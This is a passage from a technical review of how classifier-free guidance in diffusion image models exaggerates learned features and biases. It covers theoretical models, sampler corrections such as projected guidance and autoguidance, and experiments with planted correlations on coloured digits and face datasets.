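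The samples get there by overshooting. While the noise is high, guidance pushes them away from the other class and well past 2. The push fades as the classifier's confidence nears 100%, and the samples drift back. They reach the edge of the class too late in the process to spread out inside it. The formal theorem applies only when the guidance scale w is thousands of digits long, so the evidence for ordinary scales comes from simulations, in which samples also moved toward the far edge as w increased.

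The same thing happens with two overlapping Gaussians centred on −1 and 1. At large w, nearly all samples for the second class lie beyond about √w. The peak of the tilted distribution also moves outward, but only about as fast as log w.

Guidance can therefore exaggerate an unintended feature even when a sample already fits the prompt well. A picture of a woman engineer may fit the prompt perfectly, but if gender helps distinguish engineers from other people in the model, guidance can still push the picture toward maleness. The classifier determines the direction of the push. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) reports that guidance drives samples away from the classifier's decision boundary, where it is undecided, and that different classifiers send samples along entirely different paths.

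Guidance can also produce things the model never learned. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, however small the error in the scores, there are cases where strong enough guidance sends almost every sample outside the range of the data. The samples overshoot through regions where the model has seen little data, and score errors there can stop them from coming back. Such outputs are sampling errors, not amplified biases, although both get worse as w rises.

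Coarse steps can cause another kind of error. *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that for many Gaussian mixtures, guidance never lowers the classifier's confidence in the requested class, and that with DDIM it never increases the diversity of the samples. The paper also describes an exception in which three clusters lie in a line and the prompt asks for the middle one. Strong guidance can then split that cluster in two, and the guidance strength at which this happens depends on the step size. A feature with a moderate value in the training data could therefore appear in samples at two more extreme values, neither of which the model learned.

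### When the unprompted model is cruder

In the two-class examples, the unprompted distribution contains every class in full detail. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, argue that real models are different, because images made without a prompt look much worse than images made with one. They therefore represent the unprompted distribution as a single Gaussian with centre m, and the prompted distribution as a mixture of Gaussian clusters. For "engineer", the clusters might be people on building sites, people in offices and people in workshops. Each cluster has the same covariance Σ as the unprompted Gaussian, and the cluster centres μ_k are equally far from m.

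For a deterministic sampler, these assumptions lead to an exact formula for the guided distribution:

guided density = W(x) × Σ_k π_k N(x; m + w(μ_k − m), wΣ)

Here π_k is the share of cluster k, and N(x; centre, covariance) is a Gaussian density. The sum is a stretched mixture in which guidance has multiplied each cluster's covariance and its offset from m by w.

The factor W(x) comes from the starting noise. Guidance multiplies the motion toward the clusters by w, and the result is exactly the motion that an unguided sampler would follow to reach the stretched mixture. But to reproduce that mixture, the sampler would have to start from noise with w times the usual variance. It actually starts from ordinary noise, so it produces too few of the samples that need large starting values:

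W(x) = w^(n/2) exp[−((w − 1) / 2w) |z(x)|²]

In this formula, n is the number of dimensions, z(x) is the starting noise that leads to x, and |z(x)| is the size of that noise measured relative to Σ. W is largest for the image generated from zero starting noise. In this model, guidance therefore stretches every cluster's offset from the centre and concentrates samples toward that image.

### Clusters at −3 and 3

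Pfrommer and colleagues illustrate the formula with a prompted distribution made of two equal clusters at −3 and 3, each with variance 1, and an unprompted Gaussian centred on 0. At w = 3, the stretched clusters sit at −9 and 9, each with a standard deviation of √3 (about 1.7). By symmetry, zero noise leads to 0, so W pulls both clusters inward.

According to the formula, W shifts the cluster at 9 toward zero. It multiplies the density by about 1.7 at 7.3, one standard deviation below the centre, by 1.1 at 9, and by only 0.24 at 10.7, one standard deviation above the centre. About three quarters of the samples in this cluster therefore fall below 9, with a median near 8.1. The tilted distribution for the same example has its clusters at almost exactly −9 and 9, so this time the guided sampler exaggerates slightly less than its target.

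The stretched mixture has almost no probability near 0, so the pull doesn't gather the samples there. Pfrommer and colleagues prove a general limit on the pull. Relative to its maximum, W never falls off faster than a Gaussian with variance w/(w − 1), measured in units of the original clusters' spread. That variance stays above 1 however large w becomes, so W alone can't concentrate all the samples at a single point.

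The limit doesn't protect a minority, however. Pfrommer and colleagues' theorem also allows clusters of unequal size, so suppose the cluster at 3 contains 80 percent of the prompted samples and the one at −3 contains 20 percent. Applying the formula gives these shares for the larger cluster:

| w | Tilted distribution | Guided deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94% | 88% |
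| 3 | 98.5% | 93% |
| 7.5 | more than 99.99% | 98.9% |

In one dimension, a sample whose starting noise is zero, the middle of the starting distribution, ends in the larger cluster. A sample reaches the smaller cluster only if its starting noise is below about −0.84√w, which becomes rarer as w rises. The smaller cluster's share of samples therefore shrinks toward zero, but more slowly than it does in the tilted distribution.

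*Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (Metzer, Elad and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar effect in its own one-dimensional example, where the guided sampler keeps samples in a cluster that the tilted distribution removes. If this also holds for image models, the group-odds identity will often predict the right direction of a shift but overstate its size.

### Wanted and unwanted offsets

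Guidance multiplies the whole offset between a cluster and the average image. If the building-site cluster has more hard hats, more men and greyer skies than average, all three differences grow by the same factor, whether or not the user asked for those features.

The stretching makes a feature stronger within each picture, while the concentration changes how many pictures have it. That number depends less on the prompt than on the zero-noise image. If that image shows a man facing left, pictures of men facing left should become more common. A feature that the zero-noise image lacks should become rarer, even if most of the ordinary prompted pictures have it. With two clusters in one dimension, the zero-noise image always belongs to the majority, but in the many dimensions of a real image it doesn't have to.

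Other work treats both distributions as single Gaussians, but lets them vary by different amounts. Pfrommer and colleagues describe a 2026 analysis by Li, Wang and Qu, who found that guidance moves the average toward the requested class, amplifies directions specific to that class and suppresses directions that it shares with images in general. Bradley and Nakkiran's first example is a case of suppression. Extending their DDIM calculation to any pair of variances, for two Gaussians with the same centre, gives

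variance at w = prompted variance × (prompted variance / unprompted variance)^(w − 1)

If engineers in the model's pictures vary less in age than people in general, stronger guidance makes their ages more alike. If their clothing varies more than other people's, stronger guidance makes it more varied still. Pfrommer and colleagues' analysis can't show this because it assumes every Gaussian has the same covariance, and they regard the two approaches as complementary.

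### Checks on image models

Pfrommer and colleagues tested their predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, on FLUX.2-klein-base-9B, a newer text-to-image model, and on two models they had trained on ImageNet. They used four text prompts and four ImageNet classes, and generated 10,000 images for each at every guidance scale w they tried, from 0 to 12. They sorted the images made at w = 1 into clusters and followed each cluster as w rose.

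Samples moved along the line from the unprompted average to the cluster's average at w = 12, but showed no net movement along random directions. This is weak support, because the test defines the line by where the cluster ends up, and the random directions were perpendicular to it. The shape of the clusters is better evidence, because they became lopsided at high w in the way the inward pull should cause.

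A further test used prompts that leave open two common outcomes, such as whether an animal faces left or right, or the colour of a flower. Of 54 candidate prompts, 29 produced enough of both outcomes at w = 1. For each of these, Pfrommer and colleagues generated 512 images at five scales from 1 to 12, using the same starting noise every time, and had a vision-language model label them. For the left-right prompts, they also had it label mirror images, to cancel any labelling bias toward one side.

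They then needed to know what the sampler would produce from zero noise. Setting the noise to zero often gave flat or striped images, so they removed only the lowest 75 percent of the noise's spatial frequencies in each direction, which control the overall layout. They made eight images this way for each prompt and predicted an outcome only if all eight agreed.

In the five highlighted prompts, the two outcomes were almost evenly split at the neutral setting, w = 1. The predicted outcome became more common as w rose, though some images still showed the other one at w = 12. These prompts had the largest increases, so they probably overstate the typical effect. Still, they show guidance favouring one side of a feature that the prompt doesn't mention, even though the model barely favours that side at w = 1. Under the group-odds identity, guidance would not change the split if left-facing and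 right-facing animals fit the prompt equally well and were equally common without the prompt.

Metzer and colleagues measured the gap between guided samplers and the tilted distribution. They compared how much guidance raises the implicit classifier's average log-probability for the prompt with how far it moves the outputs from the ordinary prompted distribution. They proved that the tilted distribution achieves the largest gain for any given amount of movement. In DiT-XL/2, an ImageNet model, the guided sampler moved pictures of zebras further than the tilted distribution would for the same gain, at every guidance scale they tested. Some of the change that guidance makes is therefore unnecessary, even by the model's own measure of how well an image fits the prompt.

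The loss of variety also depends on the prompt. With the 4-billion-parameter FLUX.2, pictures of corgis in space all had the same pose by w = 6.25, but pictures of houses still showed different buildings and framing at w = 13.

### Samplers that reach the target

Several methods correct the mismatch. In *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025) run many samples in parallel and weight each one to compensate for the sampler's error. They then resample, duplicating samples with high weights and dropping those with low weights. With enough samples and accurate scores, the result follows the tilted distribution. According to Metzer and colleagues, Moufad and colleagues trace the gap to a missing term and reduce it by repeatedly adding and removing noise.

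A corrected sampler would remove shifts that the sampler itself causes, which might include the drift toward left-facing animals. But it would still reproduce any group shift in the tilted distribution. In the example with clusters of 80 and 20 percent, correcting the sampler at w = 3 would raise the majority's share from 93 to 98.5 percent. Users who want to keep the original 80 percent need a different target distribution, such as one with a different null branch, as in Kim and colleagues' StayFair.

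Developers often train a single network to imitate a guided sampler because the network runs faster. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that such a network reproduces whatever skew guidance introduced.

### How far the theory reaches

Bradley and Nakkiran's predictor-corrector result holds for any distribution, but it doesn't give the distribution of the finished images. The proofs about where samples end up cover only very simple distributions, and all except the theorem on score errors assume exact scores. Pfrommer and colleagues call their assumption of equal covariances unrealistic, because images in general should vary far more than images for one prompt. They also say it is unclear whether their model will still apply if developers improve unprompted generation. A single Gaussian might then be a poor model of the null branch.

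Results for one-dimensional data may not carry over to images, which have many thousands of dimensions. Pavasovic and colleagues studied guidance toward one of two clusters and found that the overshoot and the loss of variance disappear as the number of dimensions grows. Tests on image models suggest that both effects partly persist in real data, but their size has to be measured.

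## Image tests: artifacts at high guidance

As the guidance scale w rises, colours become more vivid and contrast increases. Images contain more details typical of the requested subject, layouts get simpler, and different images for the same prompt look more alike. Ho and Salimans described the loss of variety when they introduced classifier-free guidance, and GLIDE showed the same loss with text prompts. Any of these changes could be a learned feature that guidance has strengthened, or an error from extrapolating too far. Experiments that change the sampler but keep the trained network can often show which.

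### What changes as w rises

For *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance*, Esmati, Hyung and colleagues (2026) generated 5,000 images per setting from the captions of everyday photographs. Raising the guidance scale w from 7 to 15 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 increased the average colour saturation from 0.515 to 0.644, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, worsened from 35.6 to 52.7. On Flux, both measures rose at much lower guidance scales. Between w = 2 and w = 3, saturation increased from 0.391 to 0.420 and FID from 36.3 to 37.9.

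That sweep starts well above the neutral setting, but *SAGE* (2026) starts at w = 1. It tests a text-to-image model on 10,000 prompts and reports that FID rose by 31.5 points by w = 10. FID rises both when images look less real and when they are less varied, so the increase doesn't show which happened. The FLUX.2 corgis of Metzer and colleagues all ended up in the same pose, which is a clearer sign of lost variety.

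Metzer and colleagues also found that guiding an ImageNet model more strongly toward "coral reef" produced images with more corals, an example of exaggerated detail.

### Telling sampling errors from learned features

*When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures* (2026) treats saturated colour in generated video as an unintended attribute that guidance amplifies. But the model may never have learned to associate the prompt with vivid colour, and the saturation may instead be a by-product of the guidance calculation.

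One can test whether an artifact is a sampling error or something the model learned by keeping the network, the prompt and the null branch the same and changing only the rule that combines the two predictions. If the artifact disappears and the images still match the prompt as well as before, it was mostly a sampling error. If it persists, the model may have learned it, but the new rule may also have left some other sampling error in place.

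Tests of a new guidance rule also have to measure how well the images match the prompt, because lowering the guidance strength w removes artifacts of both kinds. A rule that weakens guidance would remove them too, so fewer artifacts alone would not show that the rule is better than lowering w.

Variety is harder to judge, since even a perfect sampler would lose some. Metzer and colleagues measure how much of the model's unprompted range the guided images still cover, and prove that

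extra coverage lost = gain in alignment + distance from the ordinary prompted distribution

Alignment is again the implicit classifier's average log-probability for the prompt, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For the tilted distribution, both normally grow as w rises above 1. The tilted distribution moves the least for any given gain in alignment, so only a loss of coverage greater than its own can be attributed to the sampler.

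### Splitting the guidance update

The clearest evidence concerns colour. Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, work with the denoised prediction D, the model's current guess at the finished image. Guidance adds (w − 1)Δ to it, where Δ is the prompted guess minus the unprompted one. They split Δ into a part parallel to D and a part at right angles to it. If the parallel part points the same way as D, adding it alone gives

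D + (w − 1)Δ_parallel = [1 + (w − 1) × |Δ_parallel| / |D|] × D

This is the same picture multiplied by a number above 1, which works like turning up the contrast. If the parallel part is 5 percent of the size of D, the multiplier at w = 15 is 1.7, and the sampler applies a similar multiplier at every step.

We can expect a parallel part because at high noise many images are still possible. The model's prediction is an average over them, and averages are greyish. The prompt narrows the possibilities, so the prompted prediction is usually less grey than the unprompted one. Guidance then multiplies this difference in colour, even though it comes from greater certainty about the image.

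Sadat and colleagues' method, adaptive projected guidance, removes the parallel part. It also caps the size of Δ (rescaling) and subtracts a fraction of earlier updates (reverse momentum). With Stable Diffusion XL at w = 15, it lowered saturation from 0.28 to 0.18 and contrast from 0.24 to 0.17. It barely affected how well images matched the request. On ImageNet, a classifier recognised the requested class in 96 percent of images, against 97 percent with ordinary guidance, and Stable Diffusion's CLIP score stayed at 0.31. The method also corrected misspelled signs in images from Stable Diffusion 3, including one meant to read "hello world". The network hadn't changed, so it must already have been able to spell the words.

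It is less clear which of the three changes produced the improvement. Sadat and colleagues removed them one at a time from an ImageNet model, EDM2-S, at w = 4. The last row of the table shows ordinary guidance applied only at middle noise levels, a method discussed below.

| Sampling rule | Saturation | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 0.46 | 0.48 | 10.42 |
| All three changes | 0.33 | 0.62 | 6.49 |
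| Parallel part kept | 0.37 | 0.60 | 6.63 |
| No rescaling | 0.34 | 0.56 | 7.93 |
| No reverse momentum | 0.33 | 0.61 | 6.85 |
| Middle noise levels only | 0.39 | 0.60 | 7.49 |

They conclude that the projection causes most of the drop in saturation. But with the parallel part left in, saturation still falls from 0.46 to 0.37, about 70 percent of the full improvement. The effects of the projection and the cap seem to overlap, so either can produce most of the reduction. This matters little for the question of learned content, because neither one changes the network.

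Esmati and colleagues retested the method on newer models and found it sensitive to its settings. The table shows their Stable Diffusion 3.5 results for this method and for their own, AdaMaG, which damps a similar parallel component and reduces guidance as sampling proceeds.

| Sampling rule | Saturation, w = 7 | Saturation, w = 15 | FID, w = 7 | FID, w = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 0.515 | 0.644 | 35.6 | 52.7 |
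| Projected guidance, original settings | 0.518 | 0.644 | 43.4 | 51.1 |
| Projected guidance, tuned | 0.490 | 0.505 | 42.3 | 37.3 |
| AdaMaG | 0.482 | 0.581 | 32.2 | 40.8 |

With its original settings, projected guidance did not reduce saturation. After tuning, its images at w = 15 were slightly less saturated than those from ordinary guidance at w = 7, although its FID at w = 7 was still worse than that of ordinary guidance. So tuned projected guidance can remove nearly all the extra saturation in this model without retraining. In AdaMaG's ablation on Stable Diffusion 3, damping the parallel component alone lowered saturation only slightly, from 0.52 to 0.50.

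Other work supports the same interpretation of colour. *Guidance in the Frequency Domain Enables High-Fidelity Sampling at Low CFG Scales* (2025) reports more realistic colours after adding Sadat and colleagues' projection to a different guidance method. In Metzer and colleagues' tests on two sizes of FLUX.2, projected guidance improved alignment more than ordinary guidance did when both moved the images equally far from the ordinary prompted images.

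Sadat and colleagues also tested guidance on two Gaussian clusters in 500 dimensions, using exact scores so that no learning error was possible. Under strong ordinary guidance, samples still drifted away from the true cluster centre and covered less of the cluster, and projected guidance corrected both problems. Saturation at high w is therefore best regarded as mostly a sampling error.

### Guiding only at middle noise levels

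A diffusion model settles an image roughly from coarse to fine, fixing the composition while the noise is still high. In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) switched guidance on only for a middle range of noise levels and used w = 1 everywhere else. This improved the best FID of their largest ImageNet model from 1.81 to 1.40, with guidance active in only 6 of the 32 steps.

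They then varied the upper and lower limits of the noise range in which they applied guidance, using Stable Diffusion XL at w = 16. Guidance at high noise simplified the layout, oversaturated the colours and pushed the images toward a handful of "template images" per prompt. Guidance at low noise made little visible difference. In a one-dimensional example with exact predictions, guidance at every noise level at w = 6 almost eliminated one of two clusters, and switching guidance off at high noise restored it.

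This intervention can't show whether the templates are sampling errors too, because a learned stereotype would also affect composition and setting. If a model associates "kitchen" with one style of room, guidance probably strengthens that association while the noise is high, and switching guidance off there removes that strengthening along with any overshoot. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured realism and variety, not how well the Stable Diffusion XL images matched their prompts.

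Esmati and colleagues' results add to the doubt. Their schedule applies the strongest guidance at the start, where Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found guidance harmful, and then weakens it. At the setting they chose, guidance falls to a sixteenth of its initial strength by the halfway point, unless it reaches a preset minimum first. This schedule too improved FID and saturation, in tests on Stable Diffusion 3. Esmati and colleagues also tried applying guidance only in the middle range, but found that hard to tune for their models. These two nearly opposite schedules could both help simply because ordinary guidance is too strong overall, in which case neither result is much evidence about which noise levels produce which artifact.

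### Guiding with a weaker model

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) introduced autoguidance in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*. Autoguidance replaces the null branch with a weaker model that gets the same prompt. They guided EDM2-S with a smaller network that had received a sixteenth of the training. FID was 2.56 without guidance, 2.23 with ordinary guidance and 1.34 with autoguidance.

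A control experiment explains why guiding a model with a worse version of itself works. Extrapolation repairs a fault only if the guiding model has more of the same fault. Randomly disabling 5 percent of a good model's activations worsened its FID from 2.56 to 4.98, and guiding it with a copy damaged twice as much brought FID back to 2.55. Guidance also worked when the damage was extra noise in the input. But it gave no improvement when one model had disabled activations and the other had extra noise.

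As ordinary guidance increased, an unusual palace turned into an idealised one, and the images of each class converged on a few canonical views. Autoguidance also made the images clearer but kept a wider range of compositions. So strong extrapolation isn't enough to produce canonical images. The result depends largely on what the sampler pushes away from. Ordinary guidance pushes away from images in general, which favours whatever distinguishes palaces from other images.

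This supports the learned-content explanation, but not decisively. Autoguidance changes the target distribution as well as the path, so it doesn't meet the condition that only the combining rule may change. Karras and colleagues themselves suspect a sampling problem, because the prompted and unprompted networks learn different tasks and the difference between them can make samples overshoot.

### Changing the attention temperature

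*Entropy Rectifying Guidance for Diffusion and Flow Models* (Berrada Ifriqi, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get a weaker prediction without a second model. The network's attention layers set how much each part of the image or prompt draws on every other part, using a softmax like the one that turns logits into word probabilities. Changing the temperature of that softmax blurs or distorts these weights, which impairs the prediction. The sampler then pushes away from the impaired prediction, which still has the prompt, instead of from the null branch. This temperature is separate from the one used to pick words.

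The comparison used a 1.9-billion-parameter text-to-image model and, for each method, the settings with the best average rank across several measures. Coverage in this table is the share of real images that have a generated image close by, and VQAScore measures how well an image matches its prompt.

| Guidance | Recall | Coverage | VQAScore | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.95 | 71.12 | 70.15 | 12.81 |
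| Projected | 45.15 | 73.06 | 72.47 | 11.88 |
| Autoguidance | 34.60 | 62.75 | 73.53 | 16.62 |
| Entropy rectifying | 41.43 | 73.21 | 73.96 | 13.62 |
| Entropy rectifying + projected | 50.25 | 80.50 | 73.55 | 11.37 |

The last row shows more variety and a closer match to the prompt than ordinary guidance. So ordinary guidance loses some variety that it could keep while still following the prompt. The attention method alone raised coverage slightly but lowered recall, so the evidence for this comes from the combination.

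Autoguidance had the lowest recall in the table. Berrada Ifriqi and colleagues guided the main model with an early checkpoint of the same size. Karras and colleagues had found that this works on ImageNet, though slightly less well (an FID of 1.51 instead of 1.34). The advantage in variety may therefore not carry over to every text-to-image model.

*CACFG* (2026) keeps the null branch and corrects the guidance for curvature. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the correction matched or improved FID and coverage, and its benefit grew with guidance strength. This is consistent with an error that grows with the length of the extrapolation.

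### Settings, objects and other candidates for learned content

The extra corals may well come from guidance itself rather than from sampler error. Corals distinguish a reef from other pictures, so stronger guidance should add them even with a perfect sampler. But nobody seems to have counted corals under different sampling rules at equal alignment.

*Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation* (2026) studies models that build an image token by token, as a language model writes text. It examines images decoded from only the difference between prompted and unprompted logits, which dominates as w grows without limit. These images had richer colour variation, more complex backgrounds and more detailed main objects, and for most models they had the most complex textures of any setting compared. These models have no pixel contrast for guidance to multiply, so at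 least some of the added colour and detail must come from what they learned about the prompt. The simplified layouts seen in diffusion models didn't appear, which suggests that the diffusion sampler helps cause them.

Backgrounds can differ between models even at the same guidance scale. Metzer and colleagues report that, when prompted with "a photo of a zebra", the 4-billion-parameter FLUX.2 put zebras in natural surroundings, while the 9-billion-parameter version put them against plain white. Both used ordinary guidance, so the white background probably reflects something the larger model learned. However, this is only one prompt, and they don't say how the background changes with w.

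*DIMCIM* (2025) comes closest to directly testing non-demographic defaults. It prompts a model with a concept but not its attributes, and measures how evenly the images spread over the possible attributes. Increasing guidance made the spread less even, but made the model better at producing an attribute when the prompt asked for it. We would expect this pattern if guidance amplifies learned defaults, but ordinary loss of variety from a faulty sampler would also produce it, and the comparison doesn't include a corrected sampler.

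No 2026 study appears to have measured how stereotyped backgrounds, the age of objects or cultural defaults change with guidance strength. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) measures how often Qwen-Image adds a stereotype that the prompt doesn't specify, but it varies the prompt rather than the guidance. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) compares five models across six countries and finds that prompts that don't name a country produce modern, American-looking images. Either set of prompts could be used in a guidance sweep like the one Kim and colleagues ran for gender.

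Such a sweep would need images at several values of w under both ordinary and corrected guidance, with the match to the prompt held equal. If the share of American-looking kitchens rose equally under both, the sampler would be an unlikely explanation. A CLIP score might not be enough to show that the match is equal, though. In *Exposing Blindspots*, such scores stayed flat or rose as images were repeatedly edited, while human ratings of cultural quality fell.

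## Controlled experiments with planted correlations

When a released image model puts zebras on a white background, researchers can't easily tell how often its training pictures showed them that way. They can avoid this problem by planting a correlation themselves. If they colour 80 percent of the nines in a training set of digits red, and the model then makes 90 percent of its nines red, it has amplified the colour's frequency by ten percentage points.

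### Coloured digits

Kim and colleagues coloured handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, red or green. The digits stand in for occupations and the colours for genders. The share of red images rises in even steps from 20 to 80 percent across the digits, and half of all the images are red. Kim and colleagues trained a diffusion model on them and counted how many red digits it generated at each guidance scale.

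At w = 1, the red shares differed by about two percentage points from those in the training data. The gap widened as w rose, so guidance rather than training caused most of the amplification.

About two thirds of the change came between the two lowest scales in the sweep. Sweeps of released models often start above w = 1, because images made without guidance tend to look poor. These sweeps can therefore miss the steepest part of the curve and understate the effect of guidance.

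Kim and colleagues also compared each digit's red share at w = 5 with its share at w = 1. A straight line fitted the log odds of the ten digits closely, with an R-squared of 0.95. On this line, a share of 45 percent red stays the same. Digits above that share gained red as guidance increased, and digits below it lost it.

The equal-fit formula, in which each increase of w by 1 multiplies the odds by the same factor, predicts a straight line of this kind. The line should cross at the share of red digits the model produces without a prompt. In the training data, that share is 50 percent. The crossing at 45 percent could mean the null branch draws slightly too few red digits, or it could be an error in the fit. R-squared only measures how closely the points follow a line, not whether the line is as steep as the formula predicts.

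### Why legible digits change colour at all

Surprisingly, the equal-fit formula works here even though finished digits break its assumption. A legible red nine fits the prompt "9" perfectly, while a legible red four doesn't fit at all.

Suppose all ten digits are equally common, half of all pictures are red, and 80 percent of nines are red. Then nines make up 16 percent of red pictures and 4 percent of green ones. An exact classifier gives each legible nine a fit of 1 and every other digit a fit of 0. Raising 1 or 0 to a positive power w leaves it unchanged, so the average fit stays at 0.16 for red pictures and 0.04 for green ones. The odds of red therefore stay at 4 to 1, and red nines make up 80 percent of the tilted distribution however strong the guidance is.

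As with Bradley and Nakkiran's two separated clusters, the shift may come from high noise levels, where a picture's colour can be visible when its shape isn't. When only the colour is visible, the best possible classifier gives every red picture a 16 percent chance of being a nine and every green picture a 4 percent chance. All red pictures then fit equally well, so the equal-fit formula applies.

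| What the classifier can read | Red nines at w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shape of the digit | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Only the colour | 80% | 94% | 98.5% |

If the sampler settles the colour while only the colour is readable, the extra red remains in the finished picture.

Roos and colleagues offer some evidence that colour does come first. They followed ten images from a similar model, trained on digits with coloured backgrounds, and could guess the final colour of the first six while the images were still very noisy. They regard background colour as the first feature to appear, though they checked this only for digits.

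The extra red therefore has two causes. The model learned from its data that red goes with nines, so guidance towards nines adds red rather than another colour. The sampler then exaggerates this association because it guides the picture while colour is the best available clue to the digit. An ideal guided distribution of legible digits wouldn't exaggerate it. Sampling the same digits with a corrected method, such as the resampling of Skreta and colleagues, would test this explanation. If it is right, the nines should stay 80 percent red.

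Photographs may behave differently from coloured digits. Few pictures of people show with certainty whether someone is an engineer, so how well a picture fits "engineer" is a matter of degree, and the tilted distribution itself can shift toward men. Coloured digits are probably a better model of early sampling than of what an ideal sampler would do with photographs.

### One image model and two classifiers

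Guidance makes red nines more common, perhaps because it favours whatever is already most common among the nines, or perhaps because it favours whatever the classifier treats as evidence for a nine. These two explanations usually predict the same thing in ordinary use.

Kim and colleagues separated them with classifier guidance, which uses a separate classifier network. They trained one classifier on the original digits and another on a copy with the colours reversed, so that a digit that had been red in 80 percent of its images was now red in 20 percent. They then used both classifiers to guide the same diffusion model.

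The red share of mostly red digits rose with the original classifier and fell in favor of green with the reversed one, because the reversed classifier had learned to treat red as evidence against those digits. Both runs used the same image model, with the same learned majority colors, so the majority color can't have determined the direction of the shift.

This is the clearest causal result among the experiments with planted correlations. It also suggests that debiasing the image model alone may not be enough, because a biased guidance signal can still change the images it generates.

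Researchers can't replace the classifier on its own in classifier-free guidance, because the same network generates the images and provides the implicit classifier. The nearest equivalent is to change the null branch, as StayFair does.

### Smiling and blond faces

Kim and colleagues then moved from digits to CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They planted no correlation here, but the photographs are labelled for gender, hair colour and smiling, so the true shares are known. They guided a model that generates 64-by-64-pixel faces toward "smiling" or "blond hair" at eight guidance scales from 0 to 13, with 256 images per scale and six random seeds.

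The gap between the highest and lowest share of women was 20.6 percentage points for smiling and 39.2 for blond hair. Because the sweep starts at w = 0, both figures include the expected change up to w = 1 as well as amplification.

How much of each range is legitimate depends on how strongly gender correlates with the attribute in the photographs. Suppose women make up 60 percent of all faces, 65 percent of smiling faces and 95 percent of blond faces. A perfect sampler would then raise the share of women by 5 points for smiling and 35 points for blond hair between w = 0 and w = 1. On those numbers, most of the 39.2 points for blond hair would be a correct response to the prompt, and most of the 20.6 points for smiling would be a distortion. Kim and colleagues describe the gender imbalance as weak for smiling and strong for blond hair, so the smiling result may be the better evidence of amplification,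 even though it is smaller.

Their repair approximates the condition in their parity theorem. During training, it matches the classifier's outputs for men with those for women with the same label at similar noise levels, and penalises the differences between matched values. This cut the ranges to 3.5 points for smiling and 12.4 for blond hair.

With 256 images, chance alone shifts a share near 50 percent by about three points. Chance also makes the highest and lowest values differ almost every time, so the remaining 3.5 points could be mostly noise.

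The training also draws examples so that men and women with each label appear equally often. This balancing could explain part of the improvement, but not all of it. Kim and colleagues also tested two older debiasing methods, one of which balances the groups in the same way, and these methods left ranges of 11 to 12 points for smiling and 29 to 33 for blond hair.

A classifier that guides more weakly would also produce a smaller range. In this experiment, Kim and colleagues measured gender shares and image quality, but not how often the faces were blond or smiling. FID, the distance from a set of real images, improved from 22.70 to 19.68 for blond hair. But those real images had the target mix of men and women, so the score partly reflects how closely the generated images match that mix.

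As the parity theorem implies, the repair keeps the share of women close to its value at w = 0, so guidance with a perfectly repaired classifier would produce fewer blond women than the photographs contain. This is suitable for removing the link between gender and hair colour, but not for reproducing the data.

### Coloured backgrounds and biased faces

Roos and colleagues planted stronger correlations. In Biased MNIST, each digit has its own background colour, which appears in a chosen proportion of that digit's training images. The two-digit version uses red and green, and the matching colour appears in 90 or 99 percent of images, depending on the experiment. In BFFHQ, a set of face photographs, most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men.

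In both, the planted association became more common as guidance increased. It was rarer than in the training data at low guidance scales with few denoising steps, and more common than in the training data at high scales. The same trained model could therefore reduce or amplify the bias, depending only on how Roos and colleagues sampled from it. In the two-digit model, the association also increased with guidance when they used a different, deterministic sampler.

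These sweeps start at the neutral setting, w = 1, so the whole rise is amplification relative to that setting, but only the part above the planted level is amplification relative to the data.

Planting a strong correlation also leaves little room for it to increase. If 99 percent of the training images have the matching colour, the share can rise by at most one percentage point, even if the odds rise tenfold. Kim and colleagues' range of 20 to 80 percent is better for measuring the size of an effect.

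Roos and colleagues report two different planted levels for BFFHQ. They give 95 percent in the description of the data and in the caption of a plot that varies the number of steps, but 99.5 percent in the captions of two other plots, including the guidance sweep. They may have trained on two versions of the data, or one of the numbers may be a mistake. A model that drew 97 percent matching faces would have amplified a bias of 95 percent but reduced one of 99.5 percent. The share of matching faces rises with w whichever number is right, but the claim that it exceeds the share in the training data depends on the number.

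Roos and colleagues say guidance has this effect because high scales make samples resemble the average of their class, which usually has the matching feature. Their two-digit data can't distinguish this explanation from the one based on the classifier, because the matching colour is both the majority colour and the best evidence for the digit. Kim and colleagues' reversed classifier pushed digits away from their majority colour, which favours the classifier explanation.

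### Digits that lose their planted colour

The ten-digit version of Biased MNIST produced an exception. At a guidance scale of 13 (12 in Roos and colleagues' convention), digits 0 to 5 appeared on their planted background colours more often, as expected. But the colours planted for digits 6 to 8 became too rare, and the grey planted for digit 9 disappeared.

A computer stores a colour as amounts of red, green and blue from 0 to 255, so all possible colours form a cube. Roos and colleagues suggest that guidance pushes colours away from the average and toward the corners of this cube. The colours of digits 0 to 5, such as pure red and pure yellow, are at corners. Those of digits 6 to 8, such as orange, are halfway along edges, and the grey of digit 9 is at the centre.

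The listed colour values fit this account. The average of the ten colours has red, green and blue values of about 153, 102 and 128, a slightly pinkish grey. The grey of digit 9 is about 36 units from this average, while the red of digit 0 is about 193 units away. Guidance that multiplies the distance from the average will turn a small offset into another colour rather than a purer grey.

An ideal sampler would draw from the tilted distribution and keep the grey background. A grey background is excellent evidence for a 9, because 90 percent of the nines have one and very few other digits do. The grey disappeared because of a sampling error, which happened to remove a learned bias.

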